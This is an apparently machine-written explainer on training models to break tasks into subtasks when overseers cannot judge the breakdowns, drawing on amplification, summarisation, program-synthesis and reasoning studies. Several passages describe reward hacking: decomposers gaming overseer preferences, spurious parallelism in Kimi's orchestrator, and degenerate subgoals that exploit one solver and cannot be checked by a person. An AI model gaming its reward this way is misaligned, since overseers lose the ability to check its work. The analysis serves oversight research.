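# How to train a model to break tasks down well when people cannot judge the breakdowns

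## What a learned decomposition is and why its quality is hard to score

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller problems whose answers combine to answer the original. An AI model that fails at a problem in one go can often solve the pieces, and a person who cannot judge a long piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge its parts. This second use makes decomposition a standard tool of scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

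In the early work on oversight, people decided how to split the task. Language models now often do this themselves, and a developer can train a model to do it better if something scores each split the model proposes. That score is hard to get because people use decomposition mostly when a task is too big or too specialised to judge directly, and then they often can't tell a good breakdown from a bad one either.

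### One contract, two breakdowns

Suppose a small company is about to sign a sixty-page software contract and wants to know whether any clause could ruin the company. A *decomposition*, or breakdown, is a set of subtasks plus a way of combining their answers. The *decomposer* is the model that proposes it, which some papers call a planner or an orchestrator. The *solver*, a model or a person, answers the subtasks. *Recombination* turns those answers into an answer to the whole question. The *overseer* is the person or weaker model that checks the work and whose judgement training relies on.

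Write $x$ for the task (here the contract and the question about it), $d$ for the decomposition, $q_1, \dots, q_k$ for its subtasks, $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for the solver's sub-answers and $y$ for the final answer. One run then looks like this:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; d = (q_1, \dots, q_k) \;\rightarrow\; (a_1, \dots, a_k) \;\rightarrow\; y$$

A subtask may use earlier sub-answers, so $q_3$ can refer to $a_2$.

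Suppose the contract contains a trap. Clause 9 caps the company's liability to the supplier at one year's fees. Clause 31 removes the cap for "Service Events", and clause 1 defines a Service Event so broadly that paying an invoice late counts as one. The company's liability is therefore unlimited in practice, although clauses 9 and 31 look ordinary and clause 1 is only a definition.

This contract is invented, but real ones have the same structure. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) models its test cases on London construction insurance, where a requirement holds unless an exception applies, and a further condition can override the exception. Each rule is simple, but combining them is difficult. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) plants flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. Half of its ten categories of flaw are faults inside the document,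 such as sections that contradict each other, defined terms that shift meaning and broken cross-references.

An obvious breakdown goes clause by clause, where subtask $q_i$ is to decide whether clause $i$ is harmful. Recombination reports harm if any sub-answer is "yes". Every sub-answer is a defensible "no", so $y$ is "no harmful clause", which is wrong. An overseer who rereads clause 31 next to $a_{31}$ finds nothing to correct.

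A better breakdown follows the money:

- $q_1$: Which clauses limit what the company can owe?
- $q_2$: For each limit in $a_1$, which passages anywhere in the contract remove or weaken it?
- $q_3$: Rewrite each passage in $a_2$ with the definitions of its capitalised terms written out.
- $q_4$: Which events in a normal year would trigger a passage in $a_3$?

The recombination step outputs "harm" if $a_4$ contains an event with no limit on its cost. $a_4$ includes late payment of an invoice. If the solver gets the definition wrong, an overseer can catch the mistake by comparing $a_3$ with clause 1, which requires looking at two pages.

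The clause-by-clause version is realistic, since contract review often uses a fixed list of narrow questions. *ContractEval* (2025) tests models with questions of this kind, such as when the contract takes effect, and scores them against passages that experts have marked. This approach works for finding clauses of a known type but is poorly suited to finding harm that arises from how clauses interact.

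A sensible-looking subtask can also remove the most important fact. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes an assistant reviewing a company's subscriptions. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes them easy to compare, but it hides the deadline that the review was about, which is that one annual contract renews automatically next week.

### Rewards, verifiers and ground truth

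A training signal is the number or comparison that determines which outputs a training procedure makes more likely. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a reward. A verifier is any procedure that checks an output and returns a reward. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the form of reinforcement learning now common for language models. The model generates several candidate answers to a question, and the verifier returns 1 for each correct candidate and 0 for each incorrect one. The model's parameters are then updated to make the correct candidates more likely and the others less likely. The verifier needs to have, or be able to compute, the ground truth, which is the actual right answer.

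For a decomposer, the candidates are breakdowns. If the model proposes eight ways to split the contract question and three earn a reward, the update makes it produce splits like those three a little more often, regardless of why they were rewarded. If the overseer gives high marks to long, tidy lists, the decomposer learns to produce more of them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way the score's designers did not want.

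*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that the verifier can be exact in mathematics and code, but even there it normally checks only whether an answer is right, not why the model reached it. To reward the reasons as well, the paper used access policies written as executable rules. But no program decides whether a contract is ruinous. A good lawyer could decide after a few days of reading, but the company wanted the breakdown to avoid paying for those days.

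### Who chose the split in earlier work

Iterated amplification is a scheme for training a model on questions that nobody can answer or grade directly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert $H$ works with copies of a model $X$. $H$ asks $X$ a subquestion, reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. $X$ then learns to give that answer directly from the original question. As $X$ improves, it gives $H$ better help, so the pair can move on to harder questions.

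To save the expert's time, another model, $H'$, learns to predict which subquestions $H$ asks and how $H$ combines the replies. So $H'$ is a learned decomposer of a sort, but it learned by resemblance to $H$, and nobody scored the subquestions for quality. In the experiments $H$ wasn't a person at all. A hand-written algorithm did the splitting on five toy problems. In one of them the model had to work out where an element $z$ ends up after many applications of a permutation $\sigma$, and the algorithm supplied the rule

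$$\sigma^{2m}(z) = \sigma^{m}(\sigma^{m}(z)),$$

which turns a question about 32 applications into two successive questions about 16. Learning the splits took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per problem, while ordinary supervised learning of the answers needed tens of millions of examples. These are about the easiest decompositions there are, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

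They left the split to the expert because, where no outside measure of a good answer exists, the way the expert divides the question and weighs the replies defines the task. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, where somebody has to decide which costs and risks count and how much. They added that with an outside measure, no human would need to propose a decomposition, because a model could search for whatever best predicted that measure. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a decomposer, because an outside measure is easiest to get on the tasks where oversight needs decomposition least.

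The scheme also assumes that people can identify the necessary subtasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. If the person left out the interaction subtask, the list would still look complete. Reading the contract clause by clause likewise leaves out how the clauses interact.

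Three years later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to whole novels, mostly of more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 chunks by a fixed rule based on length, with some preference for paragraph breaks. A model summarised each chunk, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until there was one summary of the book, usually in three further rounds. People compared pairs of summaries at each level, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the reward. Collecting judgements on whole books directly would have cost over fifty times as much per data point.

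Readers of the full book gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7 in just over 5% of cases, but on average rated them well below human ones. Ratings for whole-book summaries were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate from level to level. Their raters also judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step, so they treated mistakes from lower levels as fact. Splitting the book into chunks caused some errors too. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's "hand", and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only one chunk and reported a marriage proposal.

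The paper describes decomposition as two operations, splitting a task and responding to it given the sub-answers, and notes that a model could learn both. In the experiments, the model learned only to respond. Wu and colleagues suggested that learning to split tasks might relieve some of these problems, but probably not all. For example, resentment that builds slowly over many chapters, in details too small for any chapter summary, would still be hard to recover.

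### What changes once a model chooses the split

A learned decomposition can adapt to the particular input. For example, a model that has read the contract can notice that clause 31 depends on a definition and add a subtask for that definition. A list of subtasks that people write in advance cannot adapt this way, as the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) points out, but it is predictable, and its designers can add steps that guard against weaknesses they know about.

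The drawback is that training shapes the split. A rule that cuts text every few hundred words has blind spots, but they are fixed, and nothing rewards the rule for having them. Training moves a learned decomposer towards whatever scores well, and the decomposer also determines which parts the overseer sees. If breakdowns that leave out the awkward question score as well as those that include it, training does nothing to keep the question in.

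*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes an orchestrator that learned by reinforcement learning whether, when and how to hand parts of a task to other agents, whose parameters stayed fixed. Such an orchestrator can learn to do everything itself, so the developers rewarded it for creating agents. That reward can lead to what the report calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator launches many agents without dividing the work meaningfully. The developers therefore also rewarded it for subtasks that the agents finished, and gradually removed both extra rewards during training. The remaining reward was for success at the whole task and did not depend on whether a person could check the subtasks.

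It is hard to know how common this kind of training is. Zhang (2026) surveyed the field up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found Kimi to be the clearest public case. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also divide work among agents, but the companies did not disclose in their public documentation whether they train models to do this.

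### Three things "good" can mean

People who call a breakdown good may have any of these in mind:

- It is *accurate*: the final answer $y$ is right.
- It is *solvable*: for each $q_i$, this particular solver is likely to give a right $a_i$.
- It is *checkable*: if $y$ were wrong, an overseer who checked the parts would notice.

These differ in the contract example. The table adds a breakdown with only two subtasks, "summarise the contract" and "given the contract and the summary, is anything in it ruinous?", which a strong solver might well get right.

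| Breakdown and solver | Accurate | Solvable | Checkable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause by clause, any competent solver | no | yes | no |
| Limits, exceptions, definitions, triggers; competent solver | yes | yes | yes |
| The same four subtasks; solver that loses track of definitions | no | no | yes |
| Summary, then verdict; strong solver | yes | yes | no |

The company gets a wrong answer with the weak solver, but the overseer can see where the error occurred. The summary and verdict lead to the right answer, though the overseer would have to read all sixty pages to dispute it.

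Whether a subtask is solvable depends on the solver, so nobody can judge it from the breakdown alone. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn et al., 2026) shows that a decomposer trained to copy correct intermediate steps can propose steps that are logically valid but too hard for the model that has to carry them out. Solvable parts don't guarantee an accurate whole either. If a solver gets each of ten subtasks right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The whole can also be wrong when all the sub-answers are right, as in the clause-by-clause case.

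There is some direct evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and checkability. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared ways of having a model reason towards an answer. Answering subquestions separately gave the most faithful reasoning, meaning that the stated steps produced the answer, but also the lowest accuracy. The study tested one model, now old, on four question-answering tasks, and faithfulness is only part of what an overseer needs, so the size of the trade-off may not generalize. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) still treats the two as separate goals. It addresses the accuracy a model can lose when it is also trained to be checkable by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to verify.

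*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a breakdown that left out the question being asked. GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, about nine per question on average, and people were given the subtasks where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual search questions, but it did not change on three sets of questions about whether an AI or a person was being deceptive. The model had split those conversations by topic. A chat on gardening became subtasks on gardening, and none covered whether the AI in the chat was behaving suspiciously. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that "the evaluation objective disappeared at the decomposition step". The human data covered only 191 items across eight datasets, so the individual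 figures are uncertain, but the failure is easy to understand without them.

To check a decomposition, the overseer must also be able to judge its parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some subtasks of a vague research question will themselves be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how far this holds in alignment research.

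Of the three properties, checkability is probably the hardest to turn into a reward. Scoring accuracy requires the right answer to $x$, and scoring solvability requires right answers to the subtasks, or at least some sign that the solver is struggling. Checkability depends on what *would* happen if $y$ were wrong, so a run that ends in a right answer provides almost no evidence about it. Measuring it directly requires collecting answers known to be wrong, showing them to an overseer in broken-down form, and counting how many the overseer catches.

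## Imitating reference decompositions

One way to avoid judging new breakdowns is to train the decomposer to imitate breakdowns that somebody already trusts. These *reference decompositions* are either written by a person or supplied with the task. A program can then score the decomposer's output by its agreement with the reference.

### Copying the reference

In supervised training, the developer has tasks $x_i$ with references $d_i^*$ and adjusts the decomposer's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

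$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(d_i^* \mid x_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(d \mid x)$ is the probability that the decomposer writes breakdown $d$ when given task $x$. The loss is low when the model would probably have written the reference itself. Other breakdowns don't enter the formula, however good they are.

Reference decompositions take almost no effort to produce when a task is built from its parts. In *ExeDec*, Shi, Hong and colleagues (2023) generated small programs in two toy programming languages and ran them step by step. They used the result of each step as a reference subgoal and trained a decomposer to predict these subgoals. They noted that getting references for realistic code takes more effort, especially if the breakdowns should look natural.

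When tasks don't come with reference breakdowns, developers often have a stronger model write them. *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write five plans for each of several thousand mathematics problems. The developers kept a plan only if a model-based checker scored it at 80 or more and carrying it out gave the known right answer, then trained smaller models on the remaining plans. In one test, they trained Gemma 3 12B only to write plans, and an untrained copy of the model carried them out. Together, the two copies solved 83.8% of a set of competition problems. The same model trained on ordinary worked solutions solved 65.4%, though part of that gap may come from not training the copy that solved the problems.

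Plans made better references when the developers selected them for leading to a right answer as well as for the checker's score. A model trained on plans selected by score alone solved 83.3% of a set of school problems and 22.7% of a harder competition set. Adding the right-answer filter raised these figures to 87.1% and 32.1%.

### Rewarding similarity instead

Training a model to copy reference breakdowns exactly penalises it for harmless differences in wording. The alternative is to let the model propose its own breakdowns and use reinforcement learning to reward those that resemble the reference. The comparison can be crude. For example, *PEARL* (2026) trains a planner for tasks that need several software tools, and its reward depends only on whether each step uses the same tool as the matching step of a reference plan.

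Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, use a more forgiving comparison. Their decomposer splits a question into two to four sub-questions, and a second model answers these one at a time by searching Wikipedia. To score a split, a program turns every sub-question into a vector that represents its meaning. It then pairs proposed sub-questions with reference ones so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and discards pairs whose similarity is not above 0.8. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of surviving pairs, the reward is

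$$R_{\text{plan}} = \frac{2\,|\mathcal{M}|}{|S_{\text{gen}}| + |S_{\text{gold}}|},$$

where $S_{\text{gen}}$ is the proposed set and $S_{\text{gold}}$ the reference set. A perfect match earns 1, and order doesn't count.

In one example from the paper, the question is who the maternal grandfather of Antiochus X Eusebes was. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote three sub-questions: who his mother was, who her father was, and how that man was related to Antiochus. Suppose the reference has two, "Who is the mother of Antiochus X Eusebes?" and "Who is the father of #1?", where #1 stands for the first answer. If two of the model's sub-questions match the reference, the reward is $2 \cdot 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8$. If the second falls below the threshold because it is phrased differently, only one matches and the reward is 0.4. After training, the model wrote the two-question version.

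The references came from MuSiQue, a dataset of hard questions composed from simple ones, so each question comes with its own decomposition. Another model reworded these decompositions into plain English. Training on about 10,500 of them raised the decomposition score on test questions for both model sizes that Chen and colleagues tried (they show the gain only as a chart). Averaged over four question sets, and with a trained answering model throughout, the accuracy of final answers rose from 33.6% to 37.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 24.2% to 33.4% for the 3-billion one. These are single runs, but accuracy rose on every question set at both sizes. For the smaller model, adding an untrained decomposer to an untrained answering model lowered accuracy slightly, from 13.4% to 12.6%.

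*GlobalRAG* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result on the same kind of question, and its reward has separate parts, so we can see which ones helped. One part compares the dependencies between sub-questions with those in the reference, another compares the wording of matched sub-questions, and another compares their answers. Another part rewards a correct final answer. GPT-4o wrote the references, and the developers kept only those that led to the right answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several articles, the full reward gave 42.3% accuracy. Removing the comparison of dependencies lowered this to 39.6%, removing the comparison of wording to 38.1%, and removing the comparison of sub-answers to 34.7%. Matching the reference's sub-answers therefore mattered more than matching its sub-questions or their dependencies. On the smallest test set,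 with 125 questions, removing either the dependency comparison or the wording comparison didn't lower accuracy.

Luo and colleagues also phase out the similarity rewards, which fall to half strength by step 45 of 200 and close to zero by step 100. After that, the model trains almost entirely on final answers. Keeping the rewards at full strength throughout gave lower accuracy on all five test sets. *OPERA* (2025) gives the reference an even smaller role. It sometimes includes an expert breakdown among the candidates that the model's own proposals compete with, which makes the comparison more stable, but it never trains the model directly on that breakdown.

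Adding a reward for similarity to a reference plan to a reward for right answers doesn't always help. In *PLAN-TUNING*, Gemini rated each proposed plan's similarity to the reference from 0 to 1, and a right answer added 2 to the reward. Training with this reward raised a small Gemma model's accuracy on the school problems from 19.9% to 28.4%. A Qwen model's accuracy rose by about two points on the school problems but fell from 17.7% to 15.2% on the harder competition set.

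### A subgoal that is nearly right and impossible

All of these methods assume that closer to the reference is better. Work in program synthesis had already given some reason to doubt this. *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) re-examined ExeDec and found that in one of its two languages it solved most tasks through breakdowns unlike the reference. One task needed only a single operation, a running maximum. The decomposer instead specified a sorted list, so the solver sorted the list and then needed a second step to produce the correct output. Removing the decomposer reduced performance only slightly, except on programs longer than those in training and on tasks that combined operations in new ways.

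Zenkner and colleagues later developed Solver-Aware Decomposition, which trains the decomposer on what the solver can actually do. In each task, the system is given a few examples of input and output lists of numbers and has to find a program that turns each input into its output. The program is written in Deepcoder, a small language with operations such as "subtract 2 from every element" or "keep the positive values". At each step the decomposer predicts a subgoal, the list that the next operation should produce. The solver, a separate model that the paper calls a synthesizer, then writes an operation to produce it.

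Take the input $[9, 1, 4, 0, 1]$ and the output $[14, 4]$. The reference program subtracts 2 from every element, keeps the positive values and doubles them, so the first reference subgoal is

$$[7, -1, 2, -2, -1].$$

A decomposer trained only to imitate references predicts this instead:

$$[7, 0, 2, 3, -1].$$

Three of the five numbers are right, so the supervised loss is small. But no operation in the language produces this list. An operation that treats each element separately must turn equal inputs into equal outputs, and here the first 1 would have to become 0 and the second −1. Sorting or selecting can't produce it either, because the input contains no 7. The solver therefore gets a subtask with no solution, and the loss does not distinguish this mistake from a harmless one.

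To separate them, Zenkner and colleagues first train the solver on reference programs and then freeze it, meaning that its parameters no longer change. If $I$ is the current input, $O$ a proposed subgoal and $p^*$ the reference operation for this step, the reward is

$$R(O) = -\text{CE}(\text{Synth}(I, O),\, p^*).$$

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the solver gives to $p^*$ after reading $I$ and $O$. The reward is highest when the subgoal makes the solver nearly certain to write the right operation. The reference *subgoal* doesn't appear in the formula, so a different subgoal that leads the solver to the same operation can get the same reward.

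Each training step compares two subgoals for the same state $s$:

1. The decomposer draws a subgoal $O^s$ at random from its own distribution.
2. It also produces its greedy subgoal $O^g$, by choosing the most probable symbol at every position.
3. The frozen solver scores both, which gives the advantage $A = R(O^s) - R(O^g)$.
4. If $A$ is positive, the update makes $O^s$ more likely. If $A$ is negative, the update makes it less likely.

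With invented numbers, suppose the solver gives "subtract 2" a probability of 0.6 after the sampled subgoal and 0.1 after the greedy one. Then $A = \ln 0.6 - \ln 0.1 \approx 1.8$, and the decomposer moves towards the sample. Written as a loss, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[A \cdot \log \pi_\theta(O^s \mid s)\right],$$

and the full objective keeps the imitation loss beside it:

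$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \lambda H(\pi_\theta), \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

The last term rewards a small amount of variety in the proposals. Training took about 30% longer than imitation alone.

### Fewer matches, more solved tasks

The experiments used Deepcoder and a richer list language, Lambdabeam. "Longer" in the table means the models trained on programs of up to four steps and were tested on programs of five steps. Both decomposers worked with the same solver. Each cell gives the result for imitation alone, then for solver-aware training, each averaged over five training runs.

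| Test tasks | Subgoal equals reference (%) | Solver writes reference operation (%) | Whole task solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepcoder | 79.2 / 31.7 | 73.0 / 87.2 | 66.5 / 73.6 |
| Deepcoder, longer | 63.3 / 21.5 | 64.3 / 79.8 | 33.3 / 40.7 |
| Lambdabeam | 69.9 / 33.7 | 54.2 / 61.9 | 58.5 / 64.9 |
| Lambdabeam, longer | 48.5 / 21.4 | 41.3 / 49.0 | 28.5 / 32.5 |

The imitating decomposer matched the reference two to three times as often as the solver-aware decomposer but solved fewer tasks in every row. The differences in the third column are less surprising because the reward trains for almost exactly that quantity. The last column is the better test, and all four differences there are statistically significant. On 129 list puzzles from an independent source, without retraining, the solver-aware decomposer solved 42.3% and the imitating decomposer solved 33.0%.

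The evidence is weaker with Llama 3.1 8B as both decomposer and solver. Out of 200 tasks, the number solved rose from 56 to 61 with further imitation and to 69 with solver-aware training. Of the 18 tasks that only one of the two methods solved, solver-aware training solved 13, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The references were mostly good breakdowns. When Zenkner and colleagues gave the solver the true reference subgoals instead of predicted ones, it solved 94.7% of the ordinary Deepcoder tasks, far more than it did with either trained decomposer. A decomposer that copied the references perfectly would therefore have easily beaten both. Imitation probably fell short here because a learned copy is imperfect and the loss puts no particular weight on the errors that stop the solver.

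The reference decompositions failed on some tasks. Out of 2,000 test tasks per run, the solver-aware decomposer solved about 63 on Deepcoder and 110 on Lambdabeam that the oracle did not. Fewer than 2% of those Deepcoder solutions matched the reference program, and none of the Lambdabeam ones did. In one case, the reference took five steps, several of them subtractions between lists, and the solver made a mistake even though it was given every subgoal. The solver-aware decomposition had four steps: halve the second list, multiply it by the first element by element, flip the signs, and take the larger of each result and the matching element of the original second list. With the lists $[3, 7, 1, 4]$ and $[-3, -1]$, this gives $[6, 7]$, as required. A solution counts as correct if it fits the given examples and one held-out example, so it may not agree with the reference on every possible input.

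The decomposer did much worse without the imitation loss. In a single run with solver feedback alone, it matched 2–9% of reference subgoals during training and solved under 20% of test tasks. Yet on the training tasks, the solver still wrote the reference operation more than half the time. Zenkner and colleagues call the subgoals degenerate, meaning that the solver could work with them on training tasks but they were no use on new ones. This looks like reward hacking, and it matters for oversight as well as accuracy, because a subgoal that works only by triggering the right response in one particular solver doesn't describe a step that a person could check.

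### Why agreement helped in one case and not the other

In APEX-Searcher, agreement with references and final accuracy rose together, while in the list experiments the decomposer that agreed more with references solved fewer tasks. These results are compatible, partly because Chen and colleagues compared a decomposer trained on references with an untrained one, while Zenkner and colleagues compared two decomposers that had both learned from references. Imitating references can be much better than no training and still not give a particular solver the decompositions it needs. Nobody has tried a solver-aware reward on the APEX-Searcher questions, so it isn't known whether more agreement could go with less success there too.

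A near miss also does more harm in a list of numbers, where one wrong digit can make the subgoal impossible. A search model, by contrast, can answer "Who was his mother's father?" about as well as "Who is the father of #1?", and the 0.8 threshold is meant to let paraphrases through.

The number of workable breakdowns probably matters most. Zenkner and colleagues tested this with a third language, Robustfill, which builds a string from left to right, so the order of the subtasks is fixed. Both kinds of training scored 94.1% on ordinary tasks and 90.8% on longer ones. A question composed of two or three simple ones is closer to Robustfill than to Deepcoder, since there is usually one natural way to break it down. Other ways can also work, though. Luo and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 125 questions from their trained model, and the 254 correct answers used 144 distinct plans. Some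 of those plans may differ only slightly, but Luo and colleagues name training towards a single reference as a limitation of their method.

### What a reference cannot supply

References are good at keeping a decomposer's proposals sensible. The collapse without the imitation loss is the best evidence for this, and the gain from fading the similarity rewards in GlobalRAG suggests that references help most early in training. They don't show which sensible proposal suits a given solver. Solver-aware training can teach the decomposer this, but only for the solver used in training, so a developer who replaces the solver has to train the decomposer again. It also relies on the solver's cross-entropy, which isn't available when the solver is a person.

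A more serious problem for oversight is that a similarity reward trains the model to repeat the reference's omissions. In the earlier computer network example, the defender lists attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers but forgets how the two might interact. With that list as the reference, a decomposer that copies it gets the full APEX-Searcher reward of 1. A decomposer that adds the missing question gets $2 \cdot 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8$, because the extra subtask matches nothing in the reference. Training would then push the model away from the one question that could expose the error. Similarly, a clause-by-clause reference for a contract would penalize a model that added a subtask to trace the contract's definitions. None of these experiments measured whether the learned breakdowns made it easier for a person to catch a wrong answer.

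References are also hardest to get for the tasks where oversight needs them. Building tasks out of known parts can produce very hard tasks with perfect references, but a contract or a research question doesn't come with a known breakdown. Having a stronger model write the references works until the model in training is the strongest one available. The right-answer filter, which made such a difference in *PLAN-TUNING*, only works on tasks whose answers are already known. Solver-aware training has the same problem, since its reward requires the reference program $p^*$ for every training task. Zenkner and colleagues note that a solver based on search would report only whether it succeeded, or how much search it took. They expect that to be a sparser signal, because it can't distinguish between breakdowns that all succeed.

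## Scoring a breakdown by the final answer

A developer who can check final answers can train a decomposer without reference decompositions or anyone judging the breakdowns. The solver works through the proposed breakdown, a program checks the answer, and the decomposer receives an *outcome reward* if the answer is right.

### Estimating the reward by repeated attempts

Take a frozen solver. The value of a breakdown $d$ for task $x$ is the probability that this solver gets the right answer $y^*$ when it works from $d$:

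$$V(d) = P(y = y^* \mid x, d).$$

The solver's output is partly random, so the same breakdown can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The developer therefore runs $n$ attempts, counts the successes $s$, and uses the estimate $\hat V(d) = s/n$.

Suppose the decomposer proposes four breakdowns of one problem and the solver tries each one eight times. The four estimates average 0.375, and each breakdown's advantage is its estimate minus that average. The last two columns show a cruder reward, which is 1 if at least one attempt succeeded.

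| Breakdown | Successes | $\hat V$ | Standard error | Advantage | At least one success | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 | +0.375 | 1 | +0.25 |
| B | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.18 | +0.125 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.125 | 1 | +0.25 |
| D | 0 of 8 | 0 | (see below) | −0.375 | 0 | −0.75 |

With the success rate as the reward, the update makes breakdowns like A much more likely and those like B slightly more likely, and it makes those like C and D less likely by the same amounts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, usually also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their order.

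Eight attempts give a noisy estimate. The standard error is $\sqrt{\hat V(1-\hat V)/n}$, so the gap of 0.25 between B and C has a standard error of about 0.23, and another eight attempts could easily reverse their order. The formula gives D a standard error of zero, which is misleading because a breakdown that works 31% of the time would still fail all eight attempts about 5% of the time. These errors partly cancel over thousands of problems, but they slow learning. Running 128 attempts instead of eight would cut the standard error to a quarter.

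With the "at least one success" reward, A, B and C look equally good, and the decomposer learns only to avoid D. If D had succeeded once, all four advantages would be zero and the decomposer would learn nothing from the problem. The expected value of this reward is $1-(1-V)^n$. With eight attempts, improving a breakdown from a 5% success rate to 25% raises the expected reward from 0.34 to 0.90, while improving it from 25% to 75% adds only 0.10. So the decomposer gains most by making a nearly hopeless problem solvable now and then, and gains little by making a breakdown reliable. That may suit a developer who wants to find rare solutions to learn from, but it suits an overseer less well, because the overseer will probably use the breakdown once.

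Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, compared the two kinds of reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write up to ten hints for a hard mathematics problem, and a frozen 32-billion-parameter model tried to solve the problem with one hint at a time. The hints are alternative ideas, not subtasks whose answers combine, but the reward works the same way. For each problem, the small model wrote eight sets of hints, and the large model made 128 attempts per set. One reward was 1 if any attempt succeeded, and the other was the success rate of the best hint in the set.

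Labiad and colleagues tested on 1,000 problems that the large model had failed 128 times in a row. In 128 new attempts without hints, it solved 19.0% of them at least once, since it had failed some the first time by bad luck. Hints from the untrained small model raised this to 28.9%. Training the small model on "any success" raised it to 35.3%, and training it on the best hint's success rate raised it to 39.2%. The success-rate version did better even though the test counted a problem as solved after any success. Labiad and colleagues attribute this to "any success" reducing 128 results to a single bit. With about 300 training steps instead of 200, the two versions were level, so the choice mostly affected how fast the model learned. The success-rate version also became unstable much later in training.

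The method takes a lot of compute. For each problem in a training step, the large model made 1,024 attempts, and each attempt required a call to a grading model. The attempts and grading together took over 90% of the running time.

### A²D: training a decomposer without references

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind APEX-Searcher, trained a decomposer this way from nothing but mathematics problems and their answers. Their method is called A²D. The decomposer and the solver, which they call a proxy reasoner, both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each round has four steps:

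1. The decomposer writes sub-questions for a problem, under an instruction to leave out any reasoning or solution.
2. The proxy reasoner reads the original problem, with the sub-questions attached as tips, and attempts it several times.
3. The quality reward $R_Q$ is 1 if at least one attempt is right, and 0 otherwise.
4. The format reward $R_F$ is 1 if the output is marked up correctly as sub-questions, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is $R_Q \times R_F$.

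The proxy reasoner always gets the whole problem and doesn't have to answer the sub-questions, so no step combines the sub-answers. On an easy problem, almost any sub-questions would earn the reward.

To test the decomposer, Chen and colleagues gave its sub-questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts, averaged over four sets of problems:

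| Decomposer | Problems solved (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Not trained | 34.2 |
| Trained on a single attempt, no format reward | 35.3 |
| Trained on "at least one success", no format reward | 36.5 |
| Trained on "at least one success", with format reward | 38.2 |

Training therefore added four points. Each part of the reward seems to have contributed, but the differences between rows are small enough that some could be due to chance.

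A²D uses the decomposer to help train another model, the reasoner. When the reasoner rarely solves a problem alone, it tries again with the decomposer's sub-questions. It then learns to write the successful solutions without seeing the sub-questions. The next table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks before training, after ordinary GRPO and after A²D.

| Reasoner | Before | GRPO | A²D |
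| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 | 23.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.8 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 5.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

A²D beat GRPO for every model. Extra attempts don't fully explain the gain, since doubling GRPO's attempts left the first model at 23.2%. That model's three-point gain is less reliable than it looks, because more than half of it comes from two competition exams of 30 problems each, and accuracy fell slightly on the hardest benchmark. The gain was about one point for the other three models.

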